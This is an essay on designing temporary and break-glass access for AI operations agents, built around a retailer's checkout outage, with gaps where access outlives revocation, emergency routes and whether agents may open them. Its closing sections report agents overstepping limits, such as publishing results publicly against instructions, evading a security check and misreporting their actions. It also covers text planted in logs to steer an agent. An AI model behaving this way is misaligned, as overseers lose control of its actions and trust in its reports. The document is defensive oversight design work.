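Renewal can also defeat a time limit, because it doesn't need a new approval. *When watching a lease, it's not getting revoked*, a HashiCorp forum thread from a user of Vault 1.3.2, describes how HashiCorp's client software renewed each lease automatically when three quarters of it had passed and stopped only at the maximum set for the role. A program that keeps renewing a ten-minute lease with a 24-hour maximum can therefore keep its access for 24 hours. The retailer would have to set the maximum to 20 minutes.

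Vault doesn't issue leases for passwords stored in its key-value store, so an agent that reads one can use it until someone changes it. Vault can also fail to remove a temporary account. HashiCorp's *Vault Database Secret Engine Leaving Expired Credentials Utilizing a Custom revocation statement* warns that a company's own removal command may be insufficient, leaving the expired account in the database.

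### Connections that are already open

The PostgreSQL database checks a password only when a session opens, so a session opened at 02:38 stays open after the password expires at 02:40. But it checks table permissions at the start of each command, so if an administrator revokes permission to write to a table, an open session can't start new writes to it. A command that is already running will normally finish.

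The user in the forum thread found that PostgreSQL connections stayed open when Vault revoked their credentials. He added a command that finds and terminates all of the expired account's sessions. This worked in his simple tests, but in a more complicated one a long-lived connection stayed open. He suspected a mistake in his own code, but the thread ends without an explanation, and his version of Vault is old. A builder should still check the database's list of sessions after a lease ends, and make sure that any custom command both removes the account and closes its connections.

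Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, has a similar gap. Its "exec" command lets an agent open a shell inside a running container. Kubernetes checks the agent's right to do this when the shell opens, but it doesn't check the commands that the agent then sends over the open connection, so deleting the right does not normally close the shell. To close it, someone has to kill the shell's process or delete the group of containers it runs in, which may interrupt the service. Some installations also cut off long or idle connections. A company can check how its own installation behaves by opening a shell in a test system, removing the right and typing another command.

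### When a grant from 02:20 to 02:40 ends

At 02:38, two minutes before its access expires, the agent begins a four-minute restart of checkout. The table shows how long it could keep that access under different arrangements.

| What has to end | When the agent loses access |
|---|---|
| A temporary role in Google's cloud | 02:40 on paper, typically 02:42 in practice, possibly 02:47 or later |
| An Azure role assigned directly to the agent | Up to 02:50 |
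| The shortest AWS session, opened at 02:38 | 02:53 |
| A one-hour token with the rights in it, issued at 02:38 | 03:38 |
| A Kubernetes shell that is already open | When somebody closes it |

The one-hour token gives the agent 58 minutes of access after the grant ends. At 30 writes a minute, the rate assumed earlier, the agent could make 1,740 writes in that time, nearly three times the 600 it could have made during the grant.

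Shorter tokens reduce the time an agent can keep elevated access past a 02:40 deadline, but don't eliminate it. An AWS session lasts at least 15 minutes, so one opened after 02:25 expires after the deadline. A better method is to add a rule to the role in advance that denies every request after 02:40. AWS can check each request's time against the rule, so no policy change has to propagate at the deadline. The rule would also block everyone else who uses the role, so the agent needs its own role.

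### A restart that outlasts the grant

The expiry at 02:40 doesn't affect a restart that takes a single command, if the cloud platform accepts it at 02:38 and carries it out by itself. But if the agent has to send one command to stop checkout and another to start it, its access could expire between the two. The agent would stop the service, and at 02:41 the platform would reject the start command. Checkout would then be down, and the agent would no longer have the access to finish the restart or repair the outage.

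The command at 02:41 might still succeed because of the propagation delay. A procedure that overruns by a minute can therefore pass every rehearsal and then fail in an outage. Access can also end mid-operation for reasons other than expiry. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, written for users of its identity-management software, warns that a long-running job fails if someone disables or deletes its account partway through. Its example is a job that collects a list of accounts, which a company can run again, but a half-finished restart needs immediate attention.

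The simplest remedy is to refuse any step that can't finish before access expires. The latest safe start is the expiry time minus both the longest the step has ever taken and the time needed to recover if it fails. With four minutes for each, the agent could begin the restart no later than 02:32. The program that runs the agent has to enforce this limit, since the model may go ahead with only two minutes left when restoring checkout is urgent.

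A broker can instead finish an operation it has accepted, even if the grant ends partway through. It checks the approval when the agent requests the restart (the commit-time authorization described earlier), then stops and starts checkout with its own credential. The company has to decide beforehand what the broker does if the approver objects at 02:39. For a restart, the broker should probably complete the start and accept no further requests, because stopping halfway would leave the service down.

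It also helps to write steps that are safe to repeat. Setting the limit to 500 is already safe to repeat, and a restart is too if the command first checks when checkout last started and skips the restart if that was after the approval. The engineer who takes over from the agent at 02:45 can then run the whole procedure from the beginning without working out where the agent stopped.

If the agent needs more time, it should file a new request, so that a person reviews the situation again. However, Google Cloud doesn't allow two open grants with the same scope, or let a requester schedule the second to begin before the active one ends. At 02:30 the agent could schedule a second grant for 02:40, which an engineer would have to approve by then. Activation also takes time, so the agent might still be without access for several minutes. If the company has the preview feature for narrowing requests,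 the agent should be able to request the restart role alone immediately, because that request has a different scope. This is also the better request, because the limit is already at 500 and the agent no longer needs permission to change it.

### What can outlive a grant

An agent can leave things behind that keep working after all its own access has ended, even if it hasn't been hijacked. For example, it might set up a nightly job that restarts the checkout service, just to prevent another outage.

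| What remains | Why it keeps working | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| A new key or account | It has its own rights and no link to the grant | Delete it |
| A scheduled job | It runs under the scheduler's account | Remove it, or have its owner adopt it |
| A copied password | The agent, its logs or its memory may still contain it | Change the password |
| A sub-agent | It may have its own credential or session | End its access separately |
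| Queued work | Another program carries it out later, under that program's account | Cancel it, or check the approval again when it runs |

The entitlement already denies the retailer's agent the right to create credentials, but the other items are harder to prevent through permissions alone. Reading a configuration file is part of the agent's job, and the file may contain a password. Secrets need particular care because the agent can't give them back. If it read the payment provider's key during the grant, the company has to assume that the key is in the conversation history, and possibly in the history of every sub-agent that received a copy.

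### When to revoke early

Most repairs finish before the grant expires. If customers can pay again at 02:30 and the grant expires at 02:40, the last ten minutes of access are useful only to an attacker. Google lets a requester end its own active grant, and the agent's program should do this as soon as the repair is confirmed. A hijacked agent won't end its own grant, so another program should also be able to revoke it.

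| Trigger | How the company notices | What happens to a step in progress |
|---|---|---|
| The task is done | Both changes are in the log and the database accepts connections | Nothing should be running |
| Someone closes the incident | The incident system reports it | It finishes |
| The agent exceeds its scope | It tries to reach another database, create a key or edit the access policy | It stops at once, and a person takes over |
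| The agent's instructions change | Its operators deploy new instructions, tools or a new model | It finishes, but the next one needs a new approval |
| The approver objects | She presses a button, without having to give a reason | She decides |

A change to the agent's instructions is the easiest of these to overlook. The engineer approved a request from an agent with certain instructions and tools. If a colleague deploys a new version of the agent at 02:25, the account and the grant stay the same, but the agent using them may behave differently.

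An attempt to exceed the scope may be an honest mistake, such as confusing two database names. Revoking the grant is still reasonable because the company can approve another in a minute or two. Revocation through the access policy, though, is slow compared with how fast an agent acts. In the 2 to 7 minutes that a Google policy change may take to spread, an agent that makes 30 writes a minute could make another 60 to 210. A broker that looks up the grant before each action can refuse the next action after revocation.

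The person who objects must also be able to revoke the access. On AWS, this requires permission to change the policies attached to the role, which few on-call engineers have. The company should arrange this before an outage. It could give her a button that runs a small program to revoke the access, so that she doesn't need a powerful role herself.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments, described earlier, showed that a plain notice stops most capable models from continuing after a revocation. The retailer can't rely on Google's emails to give the agent that notice, because Google Cloud notifies the requester of a revocation only if the requester is a user in its Cloud Identity directory, which an agent isn't. Google also emails the administrators listed in the entitlement when a grant starts or ends, but it doesn't include revocation among the events it reports to them, so the agent's human owner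 may not hear of a revocation even if she is on that list. The agent's program can add her address to each request so that she is notified of revocations too. To inform the agent, the retailer can subscribe to Google's feed of grant changes and have the program pass them on.

### Why stopping the agent does not end its access

An engineer who sees an agent misbehaving will probably stop its process first. This is sensible, but it leaves the agent's elevated rights in place because they belong to its account. If the company's systems restart failed programs automatically, a new copy of the agent may be running seconds later under the same account, with the grant still active. Sub-agents on other machines and commands that the cloud platform has already accepted also keep running.

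Someone other than the agent could also use the account. Microsoft notes that anyone who can run code on a machine with a managed identity can use all of that identity's permissions. An attacker who got into the machine through the agent could therefore keep using those permissions after the agent had stopped. A token copied to another computer usually works there too.

Vault's leases are a partial exception, because a lease runs out on its own after the program that renews it stops, unless another copy of the program is renewing it elsewhere. Revoking access, in turn, doesn't stop the agent, which may look for another way to fix checkout. The engineer therefore needs to both stop the process and revoke the grant.

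### Clean-up in order

The order of the steps matters because an agent can quickly replace what it loses. If someone closes its database connection first, it reconnects. If someone invalidates its session first, it opens another. The retailer should work from the source of the access outwards:

1. Tell the agent to start nothing new, and bring any half-finished step to a safe state. If the agent may be hijacked, stop it immediately and have a person deal with the service.
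2. End the grant, and remove any right to assume a privileged role.
3. Invalidate the sessions and leases that the agent has already received, including those of its sub-agents.
4. Close open database connections and shells.
5. Cancel queued work and remove scheduled jobs that date from the grant.
6. Search the logs for new keys, accounts and role assignments, delete them, and change any password the agent has read.
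7. Wait for the propagation delay to pass, then attempt a harmless change with the agent's account and check that the system refuses it.

A program could do nearly all of this in seconds after a routine repair through the broker, because the agent never had a privileged credential or a direct connection. Step 6 may take days if a hijacking is suspected. Deleting the agent's account does not replace these steps, because it leaves the agent's jobs, keys and copied passwords in place. Azure also keeps the role assignments of a deleted managed identity until somebody removes them.

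The last step needs a real attempt to use the access because a list of roles can be out of date. Microsoft warns that its PowerShell tool may still show a role for around 10 minutes after it is removed. It is more dangerous when a role has disappeared from the list but a service still accepts it. The attempt could be a harmless change, such as setting the connection limit to its current value. If the attempt at 02:50 succeeds, the agent still has access, whatever the grant's status.

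## Setting up emergency access for people who work alongside agents

At 02:13 the on-call engineer answered the agent's request. On another night her phone may be off, the login system may have failed, or the agent may have broken checkout. Somebody then has to repair the service without the usual approval, and the company has to prepare for this.

### What replaces the approval

An approval can stop a bad change before it happens. Break-glass access removes that check, so the company has to notice the change immediately, keep a record of it, and repair any damage. Povey made an early argument for this tradeoff in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (1999), observing that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. In his example, a user with a deadline arrives early, finds the printer's configuration changed, and can't reach the administrator.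 Letting the user edit the configuration file would normally be unacceptable, but in this case refusing would mean a missed deadline.

Povey sorts actions into legitimate ones, which the policy allows; dangerous ones, which it forbids; and questionable ones, which may be proper but need rights the user doesn't normally have. His "optimistic" system grants questionable actions at once, and an administrator judges them afterwards. This assumes that users generally behave well and seldom need the exception, and that the administrator can recover from any damage. To make recovery possible, the system runs only actions that come with a compensating action, which returns the data to a valid state. It records both actions in a log that users can add to but not alter.

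In the checkout repair, changing the connection limit fully meets this condition, but deleting the backups doesn't meet it at all, so the emergency route shouldn't permit that step. Povey would not use optimistic access for financial systems because he thought the risk of fraud outweighed the benefit. The retailer could likewise exclude payment records from the emergency route.

Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, describe the usual method, which is to create powerful accounts in advance and log their use closely. They propose emergency levels instead. A policy p refines a policy p′, written p ⊑ p′, if p′ allows everything that p allows. If p_reg is the regular policy, the set of possible emergency levels is

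L = {p : p_reg ⊑ p and p ≠ p_reg}.

The system checks each request against the active policies, starting with the regular one, and applies the first that allows it, so an emergency level adds permissions and never removes any. The system also carries out any duties attached to that policy, such as alerting an administrator. The retailer could have a low level for changing settings and restarting services, and a high level for full administrator rights. An engineer who only has to change the connection limit would then need only the low level.

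A separate policy names the people who may activate an emergency level, but once it is active, its permissions apply to everyone the level covers. In Brucker and Petritsch's medical example, an emergency permission lets every user read any patient's record. If the retailer's level covered all operator accounts, and its agents had such accounts, an engineer who activated it for herself would also give the agents its permissions. Emergency levels should therefore cover only named people or a group that contains only people.

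In the US, the HIPAA security rule requires healthcare organizations to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency. A separate standard in the rule requires them to record and examine activity in the systems that hold this information. The rule leaves the design of the emergency procedure to each organization.

Some organizations use "break glass" for a slower process. In the Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process*, a UK government engineering team first verifies a request and seeks approval from the resource's owners, which can take "days, weeks or months". This helps when the only person who can grant access has left, but it is too slow when customers can't pay.

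### When the exception becomes routine

Hospitals have long experience with emergency access because refusing access can harm a patient. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis by Hystad (2014) on access to Norwegian patient records, contrasts hospitals, which allow access when in doubt, with other safety-critical systems, such as railway signals, which deny it.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital record system in which staff could authorize themselves. It concluded that self-authorized access was too frequent and widespread to count as an exception. According to a summary of the study in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke et al., 2021), staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way,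 and about 45% of users had done so.

These figures count records and users, so they don't give the share of all accesses that went through the exception. A record may have been opened normally twenty times and through the exception once. The figures also don't show that staff were snooping, since a nurse whose patient moves to another ward may need the exception to do her job. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and recommends fitting access control to the way care proceeds.

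Heavy use of emergency access weakens the review that is supposed to replace approval. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated a large fictional hospital and found that it could not review all its exceptions, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. Hystad found a similar problem in practice when he surveyed staff and system administrators over several rounds and took reports from one hospital trust's database. Extensive use of exceptions was still necessary, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs it produced.

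The retailer has far fewer people and emergencies than a hospital, so it can review every use of its emergency route. But emergency access could become routine there too if it is the quickest way to get ordinary work done. If engineers use it every week for the same kind of repair, the retailer should either add an entitlement for that repair or add more approvers.

The system could also verify the emergency itself. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes this for health records. In its design, the system issues a signed token once it has verified evidence of an emergency, and the token specifies what may be disclosed and for how long. The retailer's evidence could be failed payments measured by the payment system and a request that no approver has answered. None of the evidence should come from the agent's own report, because text planted in what the agent reads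 could then help trigger emergency access.

### Three emergencies and their routes

The right route depends on what has failed.

| What has gone wrong | What still works | Route |
|---|---|---|
| No approver answers | The login and elevation systems | Named people get temporary rights without approval |
| The login or elevation system is down | The production systems | A sealed emergency account that signs in another way |
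| The agent is the cause, or isn't running | The login and elevation systems, and the people | People stop the agent if necessary and do its work by hand |

For the first emergency, Google Cloud suggests an entitlement that lets selected responders act without waiting for approval. Google then has no approvers to email, so if the entitlement lists no administrators' addresses, the requester may be the only person who gets an email. A company's administrators can also switch off these notifications. The retailer should connect Google's feed of grant changes to its paging system, because an email sent at 02:25 is likely to go unread.

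In *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, the marketing-software company Emarsys proposed an emergency entitlement that would give on-call staff the Owner role for up to two hours without approval. It would be available from 17:00 to 10:00 every day. A separate entitlement for daily work needs a colleague's approval and is available on weekdays from 07:00 to 19:00. The two overlap for five hours each weekday, when staff could use the emergency entitlement to avoid asking a colleague. Neither is available between 10:00 and 17:00 on Saturdays and Sundays.

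The Owner role is also too broad for most repairs because it lets its holder change access policy. Google Cloud now lists Owner as unsupported in Privileged Access Manager and offers an Admin role instead, which raises the same concern. The retailer's first emergency entitlement should contain only the two roles needed for the checkout repair. A second entitlement could grant wider rights and trigger a more urgent alert.

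In the second emergency, such an entitlement is useless because nobody can sign in to request it. Apache SkyWalking's *Break-Glass Access* describes a narrow solution in an open-source monitoring tool. SkyWalking accepts an emergency username and password only if it normally checks logins against a company directory and its latest attempt to reach that directory failed. Once the directory works again, SkyWalking rejects the emergency login even with the right password. Open sessions continue until they time out or the user logs out.

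The emergency account works only when the connection to the directory is down, which keeps people from using it for convenience. However, someone with the password could get in without a real outage by blocking that connection. The login leaves a single warning line in the application log, so the retailer has to set up an alarm that triggers on that line. The account opens only SkyWalking, so the retailer needs another way into its cloud account.

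Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts for its own directory that exist only in the cloud, belong to no individual, and permanently hold the Global Administrator role. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) objects to standing emergency accounts and attributes a breach at Microsoft to an account with this kind of access. It proposes break-glass accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only request temporary ones, with several people approving each request.

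That would protect better against a stolen password, but it would fail in the first two emergencies. Several approvers are harder to reach than one, and an account that can only request rights needs a working elevation system. The retailer should use temporary rights without approval when the elevation system works, and keep a very small number of accounts with standing rights for when it doesn't.

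For the third emergency, AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written procedures for doing an agent's work by hand. The company using the agents lists the processes that depend on them, ranks these by the harm an interruption would do, and writes a runbook for each, starting with the most important. Each runbook covers when to start, what to do step by step, whom to call, how long the work should take, and when to return it to the agent. More than one or two people must be able to follow it.

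AWS also advises setting the conditions for starting emergency access in advance so that operators don't lose time debating them. Its examples are an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and a complete failure of the agent infrastructure for 5 minutes. These conditions detect an agent that has stopped working, but a hijacked agent can carry out harmful commands without a single error. The retailer therefore needs further conditions, such as an attempt to reach another database or a change that matches no approval. A single occurrence of any of these should be enough for a person to stop the agent.

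### Setting up the route

The company first chooses who may use emergency access. They should include someone outside the group that normally approves requests, because whatever keeps the approvers from answering may also keep them from opening emergency access. Each person should use her own account where possible. If a shared emergency account is unavoidable, she has to sign for its credentials, since the log will show only the account's name.

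The credentials then need to be stored where no agent can read them. This rules out the company wiki, chat, and any password store that an agent can open. It may also rule out an engineer's laptop, if a coding assistant on it can read her files. Brucker and Petritsch mention printed pages, smart cards and tokens. A hardware key that somebody has to touch is a good choice because an agent can't press it. AWS lists the required access credentials among the contents of a runbook, but agents often read runbooks to learn how to make repairs, so the runbook should give the location of the credentials rather than the credentials themselves.

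Next, the retailer checks that the emergency route doesn't depend on anything that may have failed. An emergency password is useless if it's in a password manager that uses the same login system, or in a safe in a locked office when the engineer is at home. AWS warns against keeping runbooks on infrastructure that the agents also need, and recommends offline copies. The emergency route also shouldn't go through the broker, which may be what has failed.

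The alarm should go off as soon as someone opens the emergency route. It has to reach at least one other person, through a channel that no agent can silence. Otherwise, an agent that manages the company's alerts could close this one as a duplicate.

Administrators can easily set a short limit on a temporary grant, but an emergency account with standing rights doesn't expire. Someone other than the user should be responsible for closing the account's sessions and disabling it after a fixed time, such as an hour, unless the user asks for longer. In SkyWalking, emergency sessions have full administrator rights by default, but administrators can choose roles with fewer rights.

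After each use, the company replaces the credentials, even if nothing went wrong, because the engineer may have typed the password into a terminal whose output an agent can read. She should also end every session opened with the old password. The company tests the new credentials before sealing them, so that it doesn't discover a mistake during the next outage.

### Suspending the agents' write access

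When an engineer uses emergency access, agents may still be working on the same system. If she raises the connection limit from 300 to 500, an agent whose instructions still list 300 could ask to change it back. An agent could also restart checkout during her repair. Blocking agents from writing during this period makes changes easier to trace to her and prevents a hijacked agent from making changes that add to the confusion.

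Suspending agents can also do harm. Another agent may be keeping the warehouse system running, and stopping it would cause a second outage. If opening the emergency route always stopped every agent, someone could open it just to stop them.

The retailer should suspend the agents' write access only on the affected systems, and the suspension should be automatic because a person under pressure may forget. The agents can keep their read access. As with an ordinary revocation, an agent should finish any step it has already begun, unless it may be causing the problem. In that case, the retailer should stop the agent immediately and suspend its access to all systems, along with the access of any agents it started.

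An emergency level of the kind Brucker and Petritsch propose can only add permissions, so the system needs a separate denial that overrides the agents' normal permissions when a person takes over. Enforcing this denial in the broker avoids the propagation delay of a role change. The agent's program should also tell the agent that a person has taken over, so that it doesn't treat the refusal as another fault to repair.

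A person should restore the agents' write access after checking that the agents have the new settings. If access returns automatically when the emergency grant ends, an agent may undo the repair a minute later.

### Advice from an agent during the emergency

An agent can search a night's logs in seconds, which helps an engineer who has just woken up. But the emergency route removes the second person who would normally read her commands. If she pastes a command that the agent wrote, the agent is in effect acting with emergency rights, and text planted in the logs could influence what she runs on the database. The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect a hurried person to notice.

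The agent may still help if it points to evidence she can check herself, such as the database's connection counter. The commands she runs should come from the procedure the service's owners wrote. If the procedure doesn't cover the situation, asking a colleague is worth a few minutes' delay, unless the damage is growing quickly. She should ignore the agent's advice entirely if the agent may have caused the outage.

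She should also work in a terminal that no agent can use, because a coding assistant with access to her session could run commands with her emergency rights. In this arrangement, a person always decides whether to open the emergency route. Whether an agent may open it is a separate question.

### Fifteen minutes without an answer

Suppose the agent files its request at 02:10 as before, but neither on-call engineer answers. The duty manager can't approve the agent's request, but she is on the emergency list and has practiced the checkout procedure. The retailer's emergency route opens after 15 minutes without an answer.

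| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The agent files its request, and the paging system calls the first engineer |
| 02:15 | The system calls the second engineer |
| 02:20 | The system calls the duty manager, who opens the runbook and confirms that payments are failing |
| 02:25 | She sees that all 300 connections are in use and requests 30 minutes under the emergency entitlement. The alarm pages the system's owner and the security team |
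| 02:26 | The broker refuses further changes to checkout by agents, and the agent's program withdraws its request |
| 02:27 | Her temporary roles take effect |
| 02:28 | She checks that the limit is still 300 and raises it to 500 |
| 02:29 | She restarts checkout |
| 02:33 | Customers can pay again |
| 02:43 | After watching for ten minutes, she ends the grant |

Withdrawing the agent's request at 02:26 prevents a colleague from approving it after the repair. The agents' write access to checkout stays suspended until the system's owner restores it.

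If the login system had also been down, the duty manager couldn't have requested the grant at 02:25. She would have taken the sealed hardware key and signed in to the emergency account. If the log had shown that the agent had lowered the limit to 300 that evening, she would have stopped the agent and revoked its access before repairing anything.

The 15-minute wait is a compromise between keeping outages short and limiting how often people skip approval. Suppose the agents make 60 urgent requests a year at night, and engineers answer 70% of them within 5 minutes and 95% within 15. A 5-minute rule would open the emergency route 18 times a year, and a 15-minute rule would open it 3 times. If the retailer can't afford to lose 15 minutes of sales, it should first try to get faster answers, for example by calling both engineers at 02:10 or letting the duty manager approve the agent's request.

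## Whether an agent may trigger emergency access itself

On the night when nobody answered, the agent proposed the right repair at 02:10, but customers could not pay until 02:33. The retailer spent most of that time waiting for a person. The outage would probably have been shorter if the agent could have triggered emergency access itself. But the company's most powerful access would then have depended on the judgment of software that reads text written by strangers.

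A company can choose among four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the agent may do in an emergency | Who or what opens the route |
|---|---|---|
| People only | Nothing beyond its ordinary request for approval | A person who notices the outage |
| Agent calls a person | Page the people on the emergency list and send them evidence | The person who answers |
| Limited self-activation | Turn on a few narrow, reversible rights | The agent, if a monitor it can't influence confirms the emergency |
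| Full self-activation | Open the whole route | The agent, with people reviewing its actions later |

### The case for each arrangement

The best argument for letting only people trigger emergency access is that a company needs it when other controls have failed, possibly because an agent got around them. Emergency access should therefore work regardless of what any agent does. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) takes this view in its design for a broker that makes agents' changes only under signed certificates. In an emergency, a certified human operator signs an override request, and the broker carries it out if the signature is valid and a separate emergency policy allows the change. Agents have no access to the emergency credentials. The design's security proof covers only changes made by agents, so the emergency path does not weaken it.

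*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) warns about a related case, in which people ask an agent to grant access or lift restrictions during an incident. Urgency, ambiguity and social pressure make exceptions seem normal, even when they are hard to reverse. The paper concludes that final authority should stay with the organization that uses the agent, not with the AI provider. This conclusion is compatible with "people only" but does not require it, because an organization could also exercise its authority through rules it writes in advance.

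An agent that has to call a person can still find a fault and collect the evidence within seconds, which is its main advantage. If the call is a mistake, somebody loses an hour's sleep, but the database doesn't change. Some experimental evidence also supports having agents ask. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference, although the difference remained after adjustment for the model, the software around it and the type of task. Unlike a sleeping engineer, the simulated user also answered every time and refused anything out of scope.

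Limited self-activation is meant for emergencies when nobody responds to the agent's request for access. Its defenders can accept that the agent will sometimes be wrong, because the company chooses rights that do little damage when misused. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose a similar arrangement in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Their agent starts with little authority and may acquire more within limits set by its owner. It can see the drawbacks of the authority it holds, so it can choose a less privileged method and give back what it no longer needs. They propose this for agents' work in general, not only for emergencies.

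The case for full self-activation is strongest in emergencies that nobody foresaw. A list of permitted repairs covers only failures that somebody anticipated, and a new kind of failure at night may need rights that are not on it. Break-glass access usually exists because refusing access can do more harm than granting it, and that reason applies whether a person or an agent asks. Requiring human approval may also add little protection, since a duty manager who has just woken up may simply do what the agent recommends.

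In Google's product, an administrator could list an agent as an emergency responder, combining two uses described earlier, emergency grants without approval and agents that raise their own rights. Google Cloud does not argue for this arrangement. Badman and Kosinski include AI agents among those who may request temporary access, but leave unclear whether an agent may use break-glass access. Microsoft's Entra would prevent part of the arrangement because it refuses agents the most powerful directory roles.

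### Confirming an emergency without the agent's account

Before the agent's rights take effect, the retailer needs to know more than that checkout is down.

| What has to be true | Where the retailer can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can't pay | The payment system's count of failed payments | Little, if the agent can't write to that system |
| No approver is available | The paging system's record of unanswered calls | A changed rota or a silenced alert |
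| The repair fits the fault | The database's connection counter | The reason the connections ran out |
| The agent did not cause the fault | The change logs of the database and the broker | Indirect effects of something the agent did earlier |

Ordinary programs can check the first two facts well, but it is harder to confirm that the repair is right. All 300 connections may be in use because the night is busy, or because a bug in checkout opens connections and never closes them. If the cause is the bug, raising the limit to 500 would only delay the next failure. A monitor can therefore confirm the emergency but only part of the agent's diagnosis, so the company should choose repairs that do little harm when the diagnosis is wrong.

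Apache SkyWalking enables its emergency login only when it detects a directory outage, so it doesn't rely on anyone's claim that there is an emergency. It repeatedly tries to connect to the directory, sign in and run a search. A single failure enables the emergency login, so a brief network fault could do so too. The retailer should require failures over several minutes, measured from more than one place.

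The monitor also has to be independent of the agent in practice. Azure SRE Agent always has permission to update monitoring settings, so an alert from that monitoring system could not confirm an emergency for it. A second AI model that reads the same logs would not be independent either.

### Staged emergencies

An attacker can also create a real emergency, as in the earlier example of someone who blocks SkyWalking's connection to its directory. At the retailer, an attacker might do this without breaking in, by flooding the shop with traffic until the database runs out of connections. The payment system, the connection counter and the agent would then all correctly report a fault.

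When an attacker stages an emergency by causing a real fault, limiting the agent's emergency rights is a better defense than improving the monitor, because more checks would only confirm the fault. An attacker who has already taken checkout down gains almost nothing if the agent can only raise the connection limit and restart checkout once. But if the agent receives full administrator rights, the attacker can also plant instructions in the checkout logs, knowing that the agent will read them while it holds those rights.

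People can fall for a staged emergency too. The duty manager at 02:25 would have seen the same failed payments and full counter. She might have noticed that the traffic looked strange, but she was in a hurry and had practiced a procedure for exactly this fault. She held only two narrow roles, which would have limited the damage in her case as well.

The emergency rights should end soon after the monitor shows that the service has recovered. Otherwise, as with SkyWalking's open sessions, a one-minute interruption can give an attacker access for much longer. The retailer should also let the agent use the emergency route only once a night for each service. If the same fault returns an hour later, either the diagnosis was wrong or somebody is causing the fault, and a person should investigate.

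An agent could in principle stage an emergency, for example by lowering the connection limit during a routine grant and requesting emergency rights later. This is why it is important to check the change logs. None of the incidents described below was staged by an agent.

### Failover and circuit breakers as a precedent

Companies already let software make urgent changes without approval. If a main database stops responding, automatic failover replaces it with a standby copy. A software circuit breaker stops sending requests to a failing service after a set number of errors and tries again later. Both can affect every customer, and engineers accept them because a person would be too slow.

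Failover is only partly comparable to full self-activation by an agent, so it gives little support for allowing it. An engineer decides in advance what triggers a failover and what it does, and she can test both. During an outage the program follows those fixed steps, and nothing a customer types into an address field can change them. An agent with full self-activation chooses its actions during the outage, based partly on what it has just read.

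It gives much more support to limited self-activation, provided the broker offers only fixed actions. Approval is still required, but the owner of checkout can give it weeks beforehand, on stated conditions, for an action such as "raise the limit to 500 and restart once".

But if the trigger and the action are both fixed, the retailer may not need an agent, because a short script could watch the connection counter and do the same thing. An agent becomes useful when the broker offers ten approved repairs and the agent has to work out which one fits the fault. It is then choosing from a list that people have examined.

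Fixed automation also goes wrong. A failover can start because the network between two healthy machines has failed, and both may then accept changes as the main database. Engineers guard against this with safeguards such as requiring a majority of machines to agree. They could develop these safeguards because the program behaves the same way each time, which makes its failures easier to study than an agent's.

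### Review of an agent that cannot be punished

As explained earlier, the prospect of a review can't deter an agent the way it deters an administrator. But a review can still make later emergencies safer if the people responsible for the agent act on the findings.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. After a model exceeded its limits during internal use, the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Some weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention. OpenAI was assessing its own work and gives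 no figures, but its account makes it plausible that review can improve an agent.

The retailer rents its model and probably can't retrain it. After an incident, the retailer can rewrite the agent's instructions, narrow the agent's rights or switch off the emergency route. These changes help only with later emergencies, so during an emergency the retailer has to rely on limits already in place.

The retailer is also the party that others will hold to account. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, the security executive Evgeny Zaretskov argues that an organization remains accountable when it uses an agent, because it chose the system, connected it and decided how much authority to give it. The threat of consequences can therefore usefully influence the people who write the entitlement, but it does so weeks before the emergency, when they decide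 which rights to include.

Review may also come too late or start from a false account. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents engaged in unsanctioned activity between 25 and 28 July 2026, and a general security alarm revealed it only on 28 July. An agent's own report is a poor starting point for review. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests.

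### How often agents exceed their authority

The model in OpenAI's July post was built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published results on a public site despite instructions to post them only internally. In another it evaded a security check and stated in its reasoning that it was doing so. OpenAI observed this during research work and does not report how often it happened. The persistence still matters for an operations agent, which may treat an unanswered access request as another obstacle to get around.

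The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

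These conditions were very different from those of a supervised operations agent. The task was to break into simulated systems, the agents had open internet access, and the institute had switched off the providers' misuse filters. An error in some instructions also led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits, though some agents overstepped the limits without that error. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading the figures as a failure rate for products on sale. It also reports that NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 that call such events "control incidents", meaning significant actions that break an agent's limits without direction from an operator or attacker.

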